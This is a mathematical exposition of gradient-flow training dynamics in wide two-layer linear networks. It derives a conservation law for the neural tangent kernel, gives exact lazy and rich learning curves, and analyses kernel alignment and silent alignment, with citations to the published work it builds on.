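It is easy to conclude from all this that nothing changes in the off-target directions. That is true of the predictor and of the feature kernel ⟨wwᵀ⟩, whose off-target eigenvalue stays at 1 because the weights there are frozen. But M also contains ⟨a²⟩I, so its off-target eigenvalue is

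1 + ⟨a²⟩.

This eigenvalue starts at 2 and grows whenever the output weights grow. In the three-dimensional example, it was growing at rate 4.5, half the rate along the target. Bordelon and Pehlevan wrote in 2022 that the feature kernel grows only in the target direction, but this does not hold for the full NTK. For two inputs perpendicular to the target, the NTK is (1 + ⟨a²⟩) x·x′, which increases during training even though the correct output is zero on both.

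The off-target error is zero, so the network learns nothing in those directions even though their kernel eigenvalue has grown. The larger eigenvalue would matter if the target changed. Suppose ⟨a²⟩ has risen from 1 to 3 by the end of training, and the target then gains a component in an off-target direction. The network would start learning that component at rate 4, up from 2 at the start of training. Training on one direction speeds up learning in all the others, though by less than along the target itself.

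### What the proof assumes

The result assumes isotropic initial weights, a zero initial function, a linear target, and inputs that are whitened or at least have β⋆ as an eigenvector of their covariance. Some of these conditions could be relaxed.

Isotropic initial weights ensure that β⋆ is an eigenvector of M(0). Suppose instead that the input weights had variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Then M(0) would have diagonal entries 5 and 2, and for the target (1, 1) the predictor would initially move along (5, 2). The direct argument would still work for a target along either axis, because the target would then be an eigenvector of M(0). The weights don't have to be Gaussian, since the matrix equations involve only their second moments. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2022) proved in *Infinite-width limit of deep linear neural networks* that the predictor of a three-layer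 linear network also converges to a deterministic limit as the width grows, including for non-Gaussian initial weights.

β starts on the target line when the initial function is zero. If instead β⋆ = (1, 0) and β(0) = (0, 0.3), the network starts with an off-target error that training has to remove. The bracket in the kernel equation also gains off-diagonal entries of 0.3γ², so M starts to mix the two directions. Random weights at finite width cause a small version of this, with a total off-target squared error of order D/N. Subtracting the network's initial output makes the predictor start at zero, but the average ⟨aw⟩ that drives the kernel keeps its off-target part.

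With whitened inputs and squared error, the predictor moves straight toward the best linear fit even when the target is nonlinear. This is because training depends on the target only through the average of y(x)x, which is that fit. For y = x₁³ + x₂ and standard Gaussian inputs, the fit is (3, 1), and the predictor never matches the target exactly because no linear network can remove the remaining error. Hajjar and Chizat proved that infinitely wide linear networks converge exponentially to the best linear fit for general targets, provided that the inputs vary in every direction. With another loss function, the nonlinear part of the target can change the direction of the error vector during training, and the predictor may then leave the straight path.

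If the inputs are not whitened, the vector that drives the weights is Σ(β⋆ − β), where Σ is the input covariance, and the predictor starts out along Σβ⋆. With variances 4 and 1 and the target (1, 1), the initial velocity is (8, 2), far from the target direction. If β⋆ is an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ, the driving vector is λ(b⋆ − b)u and the direct argument still works. When the target is linear, the squared error of a linear network depends on the inputs only through their covariance, so the input distribution need not be rotationally symmetric. For example, the argument also holds for independent coordinates that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability.

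## How does training reduce to one prediction and one kernel value?

At infinite width, the predictor stays on the line through β⋆, and β⋆ stays an eigenvector of M. Two numbers therefore describe the whole of training. One is b, the predictor's component along the target, and the other is m, the eigenvalue of M along the target, or on-target kernel value. Putting β = bu and Mu = mu into the two matrix equations and keeping only the component along u gives

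db/dt = m(b⋆ − b),

dm/dt = 4γ²b(b⋆ − b),

with b = 0 and m = 2 at the start.

Training raises ⟨w_u²⟩, the mean squared input weight along the target, and ⟨a²⟩ at the same rate, 2γ²b(b⋆ − b), so each layer contributes half of the factor 4. Both averages start at 1, so they stay equal, and each is m/2.

According to the first equation, the error decays at rate m. Integrating it gives

b⋆ − b = b⋆ exp(−∫m dt),

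so the network has learned half of the target when the accumulated kernel ∫m dt reaches ln 2, or about 0.693. If m stayed at 2, this would take 0.347 units of time. The kernel only grows while b is between 0 and b⋆, so feature learning can only shorten that time.

### A conserved quantity

Multiply the kernel equation by m. The right-hand side then contains m(b⋆ − b), which is db/dt:

m dm/dt = 4γ²b · m(b⋆ − b) = 4γ²b db/dt.

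The left side is half the derivative of m², and the right side is half the derivative of 4γ²b². The difference m² − 4γ²b² therefore never changes, and its starting value is 4:

m² − 4γ²b² = 4, or m = 2√(1 + γ²b²).

For a given γ, the kernel value m depends only on how much the network has learned, measured by b, and not separately on time. With γ = 10, m is 2.83 when b = 0.1, 10.2 when b = 0.5 and 20.1 when b = 1.

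Bordelon and Pehlevan derived this law in their 2023 paper, but they printed it as m² − 4 = 4γ²b instead of m² − 4 = 4γ²b². For γ = 1 and b = 0.5, the printed version gives m = 2.45 instead of 2.24. The two versions agree at b = 1, so checking only the end of training with b⋆ = 1 would not reveal the mistake. Equation 9 of the same paper also lacks a minus sign, and as printed it would make the error grow. Both are misprints, since the paper's later formulas use b² and Bordelon and Pehlevan had the correct sign in 2022.

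The law has a simple geometric meaning. Plot every neuron as a point with coordinates a and w_u. At the start the points form a round Gaussian cloud. Since ⟨a²⟩ = ⟨w_u²⟩ = m/2 and ⟨aw_u⟩ = γb, dividing the conservation law by 4 gives

⟨a²⟩⟨w_u²⟩ − ⟨aw_u⟩² = 1.

The left side is the determinant of the cloud's covariance matrix, which measures the cloud's squared area. Training stretches the cloud in one direction and squeezes it in the other without changing its area. The correlation between the layers, γb/√(1 + γ²b²), rises from 0 to 0.71 for γb⋆ = 1 and to 0.995 for γb⋆ = 10.

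Substituting m into the predictor equation leaves one equation for one unknown:

db/dt = 2√(1 + γ²b²) (b⋆ − b).

The target length b⋆ and the strength γ matter only through their product. To see this, write φ = b/b⋆ for the fraction learned. Then

dφ/dt = 2√(1 + (γb⋆)²φ²) (1 − φ).

Doubling the length of the target has the same effect on the learning curve as doubling γ. So a small γ doesn't guarantee lazy training, because the features will still move if the target is long enough.

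### Solution through growing and decaying weights

In 2023, Bordelon and Pehlevan solved the neuron equations by a change of variables. Along the target, each neuron obeys da/dt = γ(b⋆ − b)w_u and dw_u/dt = γ(b⋆ − b)a. Adding and subtracting these equations separates them. With

v₊ = (a + w_u)/√2,  v₋ = (a − w_u)/√2,

the combination v₊ grows at rate γ(b⋆ − b) and v₋ decays at the same rate. If we define

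I(t) = γ∫(b⋆ − b) dt,

with the integral running from 0 to t, then v₊ has grown by a factor e^I and v₋ has shrunk by a factor e^(−I). All neurons share the same I.

Initially v₊ and v₋ are independent Gaussians with variance one, so at time t their mean squares are e^(2I) and e^(−2I). The kernel is their sum, because a² + w_u² = v₊² + v₋². The predictor comes from half their difference, because aw_u = (v₊² − v₋²)/2. Therefore

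m = e^(2I) + e^(−2I) = 2cosh(2I),

γb = (e^(2I) − e^(−2I))/2 = sinh(2I).

The conservation law is now the identity cosh² − sinh² = 1.

For γ = 10 and b⋆ = 1, training ends when sinh(2I) = 10, so I = 1.50. A neuron that starts with a = 1 and w_u = 1 lies entirely along v₊, so both of its weights grow to 4.48. A neuron that starts with a = 1 and w_u = −1 lies along v₋ and pushes the output in the wrong direction, and its weights shrink to 0.22 and −0.22. The network fits the target by amplifying the neurons whose two weights already agree in sign and nearly eliminating the contribution of those whose weights are most opposed.

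We still need I as a function of time. Its derivative is γ(b⋆ − b), and γb = sinh(2I), so

dI/dt = γb⋆ − sinh(2I).

In terms of x = e^(2I), this becomes dx/dt = 1 + 2γb⋆x − x², which has a standard solution because its right-hand side is quadratic. Writing k = √(1 + γ²b⋆²), which is half the final kernel value, we get

tanh I = γb⋆ / (1 + k coth(kt)).

If T stands for tanh I, the predictor and the kernel are

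b = 2T/(γ(1 − T²)),  m = 2(1 + T²)/(1 − T²).

At small t, T is about γb⋆t and b is about 2b⋆t, as expected for a kernel that still equals 2. At large t, T tends to γb⋆/(1 + k), and b tends to b⋆.

*Position* (2025), a paper that argues for studying layerwise linear models before nonlinear ones, gives an independent derivation. It treats a network with one input, one output and any number of neurons, and its solution uses the same sums and differences of the two layers' weights. It also allows a nonzero initial output. When the initial output is zero, its expression for e^(2I) has the same form and final value as the one here, but the printed exponent is twice as large. That exponent would be right for a loss without the factor ½ that the theorem includes. With that factor, the slope p of a single balanced neuron obeys dp/dt = 2p(S − p) for a target slope S, so the exponent must be 2St, not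 4St.

### The time needed to reach a given prediction

The single equation for b also has a direct solution. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) separated the variables, moving everything that contains b to one side:

2t = ∫ dq / ((b⋆ − q)√(1 + γ²q²)), with q running from 0 to b.

With m∞ = 2√(1 + γ²b⋆²) for the final kernel value and m for the value at b, their result is

t = (1/m∞) [ artanh( 4(1 + γ²b⋆b)/(m∞m) ) − artanh(2/m∞) ].

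With γ = 1, b⋆ = 1 and b = 0.5, the final kernel value is 2.828 and the current one is 2.236. The two inverse hyperbolic tangents are 1.818 and 0.881. Dividing their difference, 0.937, by the final kernel value gives t = 0.331. Substituting this time into the explicit formula for b gives 0.50.

As b approaches b⋆, the first term grows without limit, so the network never reaches the target exactly. Near the end of training, the kernel is almost constant and the error decays as e^(−m∞t) for any γ.

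### The lazy limit

As γ goes to zero, the square root becomes 1, and the solution is the exponential curve of lazy training:

b = b⋆(1 − e^(−2t)).

Both terms of the artanh formula diverge here, but the integral it came from gives the right answer directly.

For small γ, we can expand the square root in powers of γ². To first order, the kernel is m ≈ 2 + γ²b². For b⋆ = 1, the time to learn half of the target becomes

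t ≈ 0.347 − 0.017γ².

This gives 0.330 for γ = 1, close to the exact 0.331, but an impossible −1.36 for γ = 10. Bordelon and Pehlevan showed that the series converges only for γ < 1/b⋆. This is because the expansion of √(1 + γ²b²) works only while γb is below 1, and b eventually reaches b⋆. Adding more terms therefore can't extend the lazy description to rich training.

### The rich limit

When γb is much larger than 1, √(1 + γ²b²) is close to γb, and the equation becomes

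db/dt = 2γb(b⋆ − b).

This is the logistic equation. Its solution is S-shaped, like the one *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* found for special initial weights. Growth is slow when b is small because the speed is proportional to b, and slow again near b⋆ because little error remains.

At b = 0, the right-hand side of the limiting equation is zero, so under the limiting equation a network that starts there would never learn. This rest point is unstable, since any small positive b grows. Bordelon and Pehlevan pointed out this problem in 2022 and suggested starting the equation from a small prediction ε instead.

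The full equation doesn't have this problem. At b = 0 the kernel is 2, not zero, and the predictor moves at speed 2b⋆ for every γ. The full equation also determines which ε to use. For large γ, the exact time is approximately

t ≈ (1/(2γb⋆)) ln( 2γb⋆ · b/(b⋆ − b) ),

which is the logistic solution with a starting value of ε = 1/(2γ). The random initial weights contribute the 1 under the square root, and this term carries the predictor through the region where the logistic equation would stall.

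The approximate time to reach b = b⋆/2 is ln(2γb⋆)/(2γb⋆). For b⋆ = 1, this is 0.150 at γ = 10 (exact value 0.145) and 0.0265 at γ = 100 (exact value 0.0264). Bordelon and Pehlevan gave the learning time as roughly 1/γ. Because of the logarithm, which corrects that estimate, a tenfold increase in γ makes learning only about 5.5 times faster here.

How large must γ be before the learning curve is S-shaped at all? Differentiating the single equation once more gives

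d²b/dt² = 4(b⋆ − b) [γ²b(b⋆ − 2b) − 1].

The predictor speeds up when the bracket is positive. The product b(b⋆ − 2b) is largest at b = b⋆/4, where it equals b⋆²/8, so an accelerating phase exists only if γb⋆ > √8 ≈ 2.83. With γb⋆ = 1, features change and the kernel grows by 41 percent, but the learning curve slows down throughout. A learning curve without an S-shape therefore does not prove that training is lazy. With γb⋆ = 10, the curve slows very slightly until b is 1 percent of b⋆, speeds up until b is 49 percent of b⋆, and then slows again.

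### Speeds at different γ

The table gives exact values for b⋆ = 1. For other targets, the first four columns hold with γb⋆ in place of γ. The row for γ = 0 is the lazy limit.

| γ | Final m | t to learn half | t to learn 99% | γt to learn half | γ²t to learn half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.347 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 0.331 | 1.80 | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| 10 | 20.1 | 0.145 | 0.373 | 1.45 | 14.5 |
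| 100 | 200 | 0.0264 | 0.0494 | 2.64 | 264 |

Learning in time t is always faster with a larger γ, because √(1 + γ²b²) increases with γ at every positive b. At γ = 100 the final kernel is 100 times larger than in the lazy limit, but the time to learn half of the target falls by a factor of only 13, because most of the kernel's growth comes late. The kernel's average over the first half of learning is 0.693/0.0264, or about 26, and the kernel itself reaches 100 only when the network has learned half of the target.

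A large γ speeds up the later part of training more than the early part. The lazy network takes 6.6 times as long to learn 99 percent of the target as to learn half of it, while the network with γ = 100 takes only 1.9 times as long. Late in training, the kernel of the γ = 100 network is near 200, so the remaining error shrinks quickly.

These comparisons depend on the factor γ² in the learning rate, Nγ², which makes the loss start to fall at the same rate, 2b⋆², for every γ. Without that factor, the order reverses. If the learning rate were N for every network, the elapsed time would be γ²t, and the network with γ = 100 would take about 800 times as long to learn half of the target as the one with γ = 1. With a learning rate of Nγ, the elapsed time would be γt, and it would take 8 times as long. The learning rate changes how fast a network moves along its path in the plane of b and m, but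 not the path itself. Bordelon and Pehlevan's 2022 paper states that feature learning strictly accelerates training, which is correct for their learning rate, but the acceleration depends on that choice as well as on the features.

In nonlinear networks too, the effect of γ on training speed depends on how the learning rate scales with γ. With a learning rate proportional to γ², Bordelon and Pehlevan found that larger γ sped up the training of a network with three hidden layers on ten CIFAR-10 images, and of a convolutional network that learned to tell boats from planes. Atanasov and colleagues instead searched for the best learning rate at each γ. They found that it grows as γ² when γ is small, but only as γ^(2/L) when γ is large, where L is the number of weight layers. For two layers, γ^(2/L) is γ. The best learning rate grows more slowly at large γ because the kernel grows during training,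 so gradient descent with finite steps needs smaller ones.

A comparison at the best learning rate should therefore measure time as t for lazy networks and as γt for very rich ones. Measured as γt, the time to learn half of a target with b⋆ = 1 is about ½ ln(2γ). This time grows slowly and without limit as γ increases, which is consistent with the long plateaus that Atanasov and colleagues observed at large γ.

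### The same equations for a fixed set of examples

So far the loss has been an average over the whole input distribution. Training on a single example gives the same two equations. Let the example be a vector x of length one with target y, and let the loss be ½(y − f)², where f is the network's output on x. Neuron i has the activation hᵢ = wᵢ·x, and gradient flow gives

daᵢ/dt = γ(y − f)hᵢ,  dhᵢ/dt = γ(y − f)aᵢ.

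These match the equations for a and w_u. The output is f = ⟨ah⟩/γ, and the kernel of the example with itself is K = ⟨h²⟩ + ⟨a²⟩, which starts at 2. Therefore

df/dt = K(y − f),  dK/dt = 4γ²f(y − f),

and K = 2√(1 + γ²f²). The prediction f has replaced b, the target y has replaced b⋆, and K has replaced m. With γ = 10 and y = 1, the output reaches 0.5 at t = 0.145, as in the table. If the example has squared length ℓ instead of 1, the curve is the same for a target of y/√ℓ, with a clock that runs ℓ times faster.

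For P whitened examples of length one, the output vector stays parallel to the target vector, so we only need to track its length f and the kernel's eigenvalue K in that direction. These two numbers again obey the equations above, where y is now the length of the target vector. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. If we averaged over the examples instead, learning would take P times as long.

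The three whitened examples have targets 3, −1 and 2, so the target vector has length √14 ≈ 3.74. For γ = 1, all three outputs reach half their targets at t = 0.245, and the kernel along the target vector ends at 2√15 ≈ 7.75.

Adding examples also makes training richer at fixed γ, because all the examples change the same output weights. If 100 whitened examples all have targets of +1 or −1, the target vector has length 10. With γ = 1, their learning curve matches the row for γ = 10, and the kernel along the target vector ends at 20.1.

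Bordelon and Pehlevan set out the correspondence in 2023, and its main entries are:

| | Full input distribution | P whitened examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learned so far | predictor component b | length f of the output vector |
| Goal | target length b⋆ | length of the target vector |
| Kernel value | m, along β⋆ | K, along the target vector |
| Directions with zero prediction | D − 1 | P − 1 |
| Loss that falls to zero | test loss | training loss |

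The last row limits what we can conclude from the match. At most D vectors in D dimensions can be orthogonal, so a whitened training set never has more examples than input coordinates. If it has fewer, the network fits every example but learns only the part of β⋆ that lies in the span of the examples. With 10 examples in 100 dimensions and a randomly oriented target, this part contains on average a tenth of β⋆'s squared length. The training loss goes to zero along the curve above, while about 90 percent of the initial test loss remains.

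Randomly drawn examples approximate the cases in the table's two columns in opposite limits. When D is much larger than P, random Gaussian inputs, scaled to a length of about one, are nearly orthogonal. In 10,000 dimensions, the inner product of two of them typically has magnitude 0.01. When P is much larger than D, the sample covariance of the unscaled inputs is close to the identity, and training on the samples approaches training on the full distribution. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, obtained this limit for repeated training on one dataset as P/D grows, and for training on a fresh batch at every step as the ratio of batch size to D grows.

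The sample becomes white gradually as the number of examples per input coordinate grows. At 100 examples per coordinate, its variance still ranges from about 0.81 to 1.21, depending on the direction. When P and D are comparable, neither the examples nor the input coordinates are close to white, and b and m are no longer enough to describe training. The 2025 theory handles this case by tracking how errors at one time depend on errors at all earlier times.

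## How far does the kernel align with the target, and does it do so before the loss falls?

The amount learned, b, fixes the kernel's value along the target, but alignment also depends on the kernel's values in the other directions. Write

c = √(1 + γ²b²),

so that m = 2c. The mean squared output weight ⟨a²⟩ and the mean squared input weight along the target both equal c. In every off-target direction, the mean squared input weight stays at 1. Adding these up gives the eigenvalues of the feature kernel and of the full weight-product kernel M:

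| | Along the target | In each off-target direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature kernel ⟨wwᵀ⟩ | c | 1 | c |
| Full kernel M | 2c | 1 + c | 2c/(1 + c) |

The ratio for M equals 2 − 2/(1 + c). It starts at 1 and approaches 2 as c grows, but stays below 2. The feature kernel's ratio is c, which has no upper limit. With γb⋆ = 10, training ends with ratios of 1.82 for M and 10.05 for the feature kernel. With γb⋆ = 100, they are 1.98 and 100.

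M's ratio stays below 2 because the output weights strengthen every direction as much as the input weights strengthen the target direction alone. Different learning rates for the two layers would not change this. If the input weights trained ten times faster, they would grow ten times as much along the target, but the output weights' contribution to the kernel would also be weighted ten times as heavily, because that contribution comes from training the input weights.

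As soon as b is positive, c exceeds 1 and the target direction is the top eigenvector of both kernels, so by this measure alignment is immediate. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) reports that the top eigenfunction of a linear network's NTK turns toward the target during training, but the NTK as a whole is not fully aligned even after infinite time. The eigenvalue ratios explain how the top eigenfunction can align with the target while the whole kernel does not fully align.

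### Alignment in a hundred dimensions

For a kernel whose target eigenvalue is ρ times each of the others, the cosine similarity with the target is

A = ρ/√(ρ² + D − 1).

The alignment exceeds 0.71 only when the ratio ρ exceeds √(D − 1), which is about 10 for D = 100. The feature kernel's ratio can grow that large, but M's stays below 2, so M's alignment is always less than 2/√(D + 3).

For D = 100, M starts at 0.10 and can rise to at most about 0.197. It ends at 0.180 for γb⋆ = 10 and at 0.195 for γb⋆ = 100. The feature kernel's alignment also starts at 0.10, but ends at 0.71 for γb⋆ = 10 and at 0.995 for γb⋆ = 100.

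The two kernels differ because the cosine's denominator contains the sum of all squared eigenvalues, including the 99 off-target ones. At the end of training with γb⋆ = 100, M has one eigenvalue of 200 in the target direction and 99 eigenvalues of 101, so the target direction accounts for about 4 percent of that sum. The feature kernel has one eigenvalue of 100 in the target direction and 99 eigenvalues of 1, so the target direction accounts for 99 percent.

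In high dimensions, M grows a lot but barely changes shape. For very large γ, it becomes proportional to I + uuᵀ, where u is the unit vector along the target. In 100 dimensions, the initial kernel 2I already has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with this final matrix.

Which kernel matters depends on which weights we retrain. Suppose a trained network with γb⋆ = 10 has to learn a new target. If we retrain only the output weights, the feature kernel sets the speed, and the network learns changes along the old target about ten times as fast as changes in other directions. If we retrain all the weights, M sets the speed, and changes along the old target are learned only about 1.8 times as fast at the start (20.1 against 11.05).

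The ratio also affects how many examples a new task needs. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) calculates the expected test error of regression with a kernel of the form xᵀ(I + (ρ − 1)uuᵀ)x′. When the new target lies along the old one, a larger ρ always lowers the error. Fitting new output weights to the trained hidden layer uses the feature kernel, whose ρ is c, so this kind of transfer can benefit from a ratio much larger than the factor of 2 available in M.

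### How much of the alignment comes before the loss falls?

With γ = 100, b⋆ = 1 and D = 100, the error is 0.95 when b reaches 0.05, so 90 percent of the loss remains. At that point γb = 5 and c = √26, or about 5.10, so M has the eigenvalue 10.2 along the target and 6.10 elsewhere. Their ratio is 1.67, about two thirds of the way from 1 to its final value of 1.98. The feature kernel has a cosine of only 0.46, less than half its final value of 0.995.

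The next table repeats the calculation for other values of γb⋆, again with D = 100. "Early" means the network has learned 5 percent of the target.

| γb⋆ | Ratio for M, early | Ratio for M, final | Feature-kernel cosine, early | Feature-kernel cosine, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.82 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 0.46 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With γb⋆ = 10, the learning curve is S-shaped and the features end up well aligned. But almost all of the alignment happens while the loss is falling, so an S-shaped curve is not evidence that the features aligned before the loss fell.

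To see why the feature kernel needs a larger γb⋆ than M does, split each kernel into a part that grows and a part that stays fixed:

M = c(I + uuᵀ) + (I − uuᵀ),

⟨wwᵀ⟩ = c uuᵀ + (I − uuᵀ).

M and the feature kernel have the same fixed part, I − uuᵀ, which comes from the frozen off-target input weights. Its size, measured by the norm used in the cosine, is √(D − 1). The growing part of M has size c√(D + 3), which is about c times the size of the fixed part in any dimension, so M comes close to its final shape once c is well above 1. The growing part of the feature kernel occupies a single direction, so its size is c, and it outweighs the fixed part only when c exceeds √(D − 1).

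At that point the feature kernel's cosine is 0.71. Since c is close to γb when it is large, the network reaches this point when b is about √D/γ, having learned a fraction

b/b⋆ ≈ √D/(γb⋆)

of the target. This fraction is small only if γb⋆ is well above √D. For 90 percent of the loss to remain, the fraction must be 0.05, so γb⋆ must be about 20√D. That is 200 for 100 input coordinates and 2,000 for 10,000. For M, the corresponding condition is that γb⋆ is well above 1, whatever the dimension.

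Measured in training time, the separation is smaller. While the error is still close to b⋆, the exact solution gives c ≈ cosh(2b⋆τ), with τ = γt. The feature kernel reaches a cosine of 0.71 at about

τ = ln(2√D)/(2b⋆),

and the network learns half of the target at about τ = ln(2γb⋆)/(2b⋆). With D = 100, b⋆ = 1 and γ = 1,000, these times are 1.50 and 3.80. The feature kernel takes almost 40 percent of the time needed to learn half of the target, but during that time the loss falls by only about 2 percent. Making γ ten times larger postpones learning by only 1.15 units of τ.

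### Silent alignment from small initial weights

*Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* introduced the term silent alignment for training in which the kernel first turns toward the target, then grows without changing shape as the loss falls. The second stage is as important as the first because it determines which function the trained network computes on new inputs.

The paper's two-layer linear network, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢ·x), has no output factor and trains with a learning rate of 1 from small random weights. If every weight starts with variance σ²/N, the change of variables between large γ and small initial weights makes this network equivalent to the one studied so far, with σ² = 1/γ and training time τ. The paper's kernel is then M/γ. In the paper, the input weights have variance σ²/D instead, which changes some constants. The target length b⋆ is s in the paper's notation.

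**The alignment phase.** When all weights are small, the output is nearly zero and the error stays close to the full target b⋆u. With a constant error, the neuron equations become linear. Let q be half the kernel's eigenvalue along the target, and let b be the predictor's component there, as before. They obey

dq/dτ = 2b⋆b,  db/dτ = 2b⋆q.

If b starts at zero and q starts at q₀, the solution is

q = q₀ cosh(2b⋆τ),  b = q₀ sinh(2b⋆τ).

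The kernel matrix is then approximately

q₀ cosh(2b⋆τ)(I + uuᵀ),

where the paper writes ββᵀ for uuᵀ. Since q₀ = σ² = 1/γ, these formulas are the early part of the exact solution m = 2cosh(2I), γb = sinh(2I), with I = b⋆τ. The stated error in the kernel is of order σ², which is as large as the kernel itself at the start. The formula therefore describes the kernel's shape only after the hyperbolic cosine has become much larger than 1.

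The paper estimates that alignment takes a time of about 1/b⋆, regardless of σ. At τ = 1/b⋆, c is cosh(2), or 3.76, and the ratio for M is 1.58. With σ = 0.01 and b⋆ = 1, the predictor has reached only 0.0004 by then, and more than 99.9 percent of the loss remains. The feature kernel takes longer to align in high dimensions, and for D = 100 its cosine is 0.35 at τ = 1/b⋆.

The second phase, fitting, depends on a conservation law. For every pair of neurons, aᵢaⱼ and wᵢ·wⱼ change at the same rate by the product rule, so their difference stays constant. That difference is very small because all the weights start very small, so wᵢ·wⱼ ≈ aᵢaⱼ once the weights have grown far beyond their initial size. This is possible for all pairs only if the input weight vectors lie along one line, with lengths proportional to their neurons' output weights. The alignment phase has already turned them toward the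 target direction u, so wᵢ ≈ aᵢu.

The whole network now depends on one number, S = Σᵢ aᵢ², which the paper calls u(t)². The predictor's component along the target is S, and the kernel matrix is

S(I + uuᵀ).

Only the factor S changes from here on. It obeys the logistic equation dS/dτ = 2S(b⋆ − S), whose solution is

S = b⋆e^(2b⋆τ) / (e^(2b⋆τ) − 1 + b⋆/S₀).

S starts at S₀, which is of order σ², and rises to b⋆, so the final kernel is b⋆(I + uuᵀ). Its eigenvalue is 2b⋆ along the target and b⋆ in every other direction, so the limiting ratio of the two is 2.

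### When does the loss start to fall?

The formula for S also gives the time at which learning becomes visible. Setting S = b⋆/2 and solving for τ gives

τ = (1/(2b⋆)) ln(b⋆/S₀ − 1) ≈ (1/(2b⋆)) ln(b⋆/σ²).

The main text of *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* gives twice this value, (1/b⋆) ln(b⋆/σ²), because its condition for the transition uses e^(b⋆τ) instead of the e^(2b⋆τ) in the solution. One figure caption gives ½ ln(b⋆/σ²), which is correct for b⋆ = 1.

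With σ = 0.01, b⋆ = 1 and S₀ = σ², the network reaches half the target at τ = 4.6. At τ = 9.2, the time in the main text, the formula gives S = 0.9999, so training is practically over.

A more careful calculation uses S₀ = q₀/2, as an appendix to the paper does, because only the combination v₊ of the two layers' weights grows, and it carries half of the initial squared weight. The halfway time is then ln(2b⋆/σ²)/(2b⋆), or 4.95 in the example. With σ² = 1/γ, this becomes ln(2γb⋆)/(2b⋆), which matches the rich limit of the exact solution.

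A later theory also has the factor of 2. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) analyzes networks with many outputs, whose targets contain several directions of different strengths. In the limit of small initial weights, such a network learns a direction of strength s at time log(1/ρ)/(2s), where ρ is proportional to the initial squared weights.

The alignment time doesn't depend on σ, but learning starts later as σ shrinks. For b⋆ = 1, it starts at 2.3 units of time for σ = 0.1, at 4.6 for σ = 0.01 and at 9.2 for σ = 0.0001. A small enough σ can make the gap between alignment and the onset of learning arbitrarily long, but doubling the time to onset requires squaring σ.

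Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan checked these results in simulations of linear networks. The time needed to halve the loss grew with the logarithm of 1/σ², as predicted. At σ = 0.0001, the kernel's alignment rose to its predicted maximum before the loss fell much. The formulas for q and b also matched simulations of networks with 25 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, and with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons.

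### Why the trained network is a kernel regression

Kernel regression fits P training examples with a function of the form

f(x) = Σ_μ α_μ K(x, x_μ),

where the coefficients α = K⁻¹y make the function match the training targets. Here K⁻¹ is the inverse of the P×P matrix of kernel values between training examples. A lazy network that starts from zero output ends up as a kernel regression with its initial NTK, since that kernel never changes. A rich network's kernel does change, and in general its final function depends on the kernel's whole history. Silent alignment is an exception, because the network then ends up as a kernel regression with its final NTK.

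The proof in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* splits training at the time t₁ when the kernel stops changing shape. Before t₁, the kernel has a small size ε but can change in any way. After t₁, it equals g(t)K∞, where K∞ is the final kernel and the scalar g(t) increases over time.

1. Before t₁, the training errors change at a rate given by the kernel times the errors. The kernel has no negative eigenvalues, so the errors never grow in total size. Their total change is therefore at most of order εt₁, and at t₁ the network still has almost all of its fitting to do.

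2. After t₁, the vector of training errors Δ obeys dΔ/dt = −g(t)K∞Δ. Now measure time with a clock h that runs at speed g(t). The equation becomes dΔ/dh = −K∞Δ, in which the kernel is constant, and its solution is Δ = exp(−hK∞)y, up to the small change from before t₁.

3. The prediction at a new input x changes at the rate df(x)/dh = k∞(x)·Δ, where k∞(x) lists the final kernel's values between x and the training examples. Integrating over h from zero to infinity gives f(x) = k∞(x)·K∞⁻¹y.

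This is the kernel regression formula. A change in the kernel's scale only speeds up or slows down training, so the answer does not depend on g(t). For a two-layer network, the remaining error is of order σ² and vanishes as the initial weights shrink.

If the kernel's shape changes too late, kernel regression with the final kernel may not match the trained network. Suppose there is one training example x₁ with target 1, and K(x₁, x₁) = 1 throughout. For a new input x, let K(x, x₁) be 0 at first and jump to 1 when the network has learned half of the training target. Kernel regression with the final kernel predicts 1 at x, because K(x, x₁) now equals K(x₁, x₁). The network predicts only 0.5, because its output at x did not change while it learned the first half of the target. If the jump had come before any learning, both would predict 1.

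Two-layer linear networks are a poor test of this result, because their initial kernel leads to the same function as their final one. Consider a whitened training set with fewer examples than input coordinates, so that many predictors fit it exactly. Let bu be the shortest of them, with length b and direction u. Every other fit has the form bu + v, where v is perpendicular to all the training inputs and therefore to u. Kernel regression with xᵀ(I + (ρ − 1)uuᵀ)x′ chooses the fit that minimizes

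b²/ρ + |v|².

The minimum is at v = 0 for every positive ρ, so the initial kernel (ρ = 1), the final kernel (ρ near 2) and every kernel in between give the same predictions. This observation appears in an appendix to the paper. Testing whether a network's final kernel describes its function better than the initial one requires a nonlinear network.

### Tests on whitened images

Early alignment is also plausible in nonlinear networks with small initial weights. For networks whose output is multiplied by λ² when all weights are multiplied by λ, such as two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms, the paper finds that early in training the gradients that make up the NTK change faster than the loss, in relative terms, by a factor of order 1/σ². The kernel can therefore align before the loss falls, but this is not guaranteed, because the kernel could still be changing shape when the loss starts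 to fall.

In their 2021 experiments, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan checked the timing of the alignment by tracking the cosine between the matrix of NTK values on the training images and the rank-one matrix built from the labels. To check the final function, they compared the trained network's outputs on test images with those of kernel regressions that used the initial and the final NTK.

The first network was a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST. The alignment settled around t = 50, while the kernel's size and the loss began to change around t = 300. Regression with the final NTK described the network's outputs well, unlike regression with the initial NTK. A repeat of the experiment used 1,000 whitened images from two classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and a network with 100 hidden neurons and σ = 0.1.

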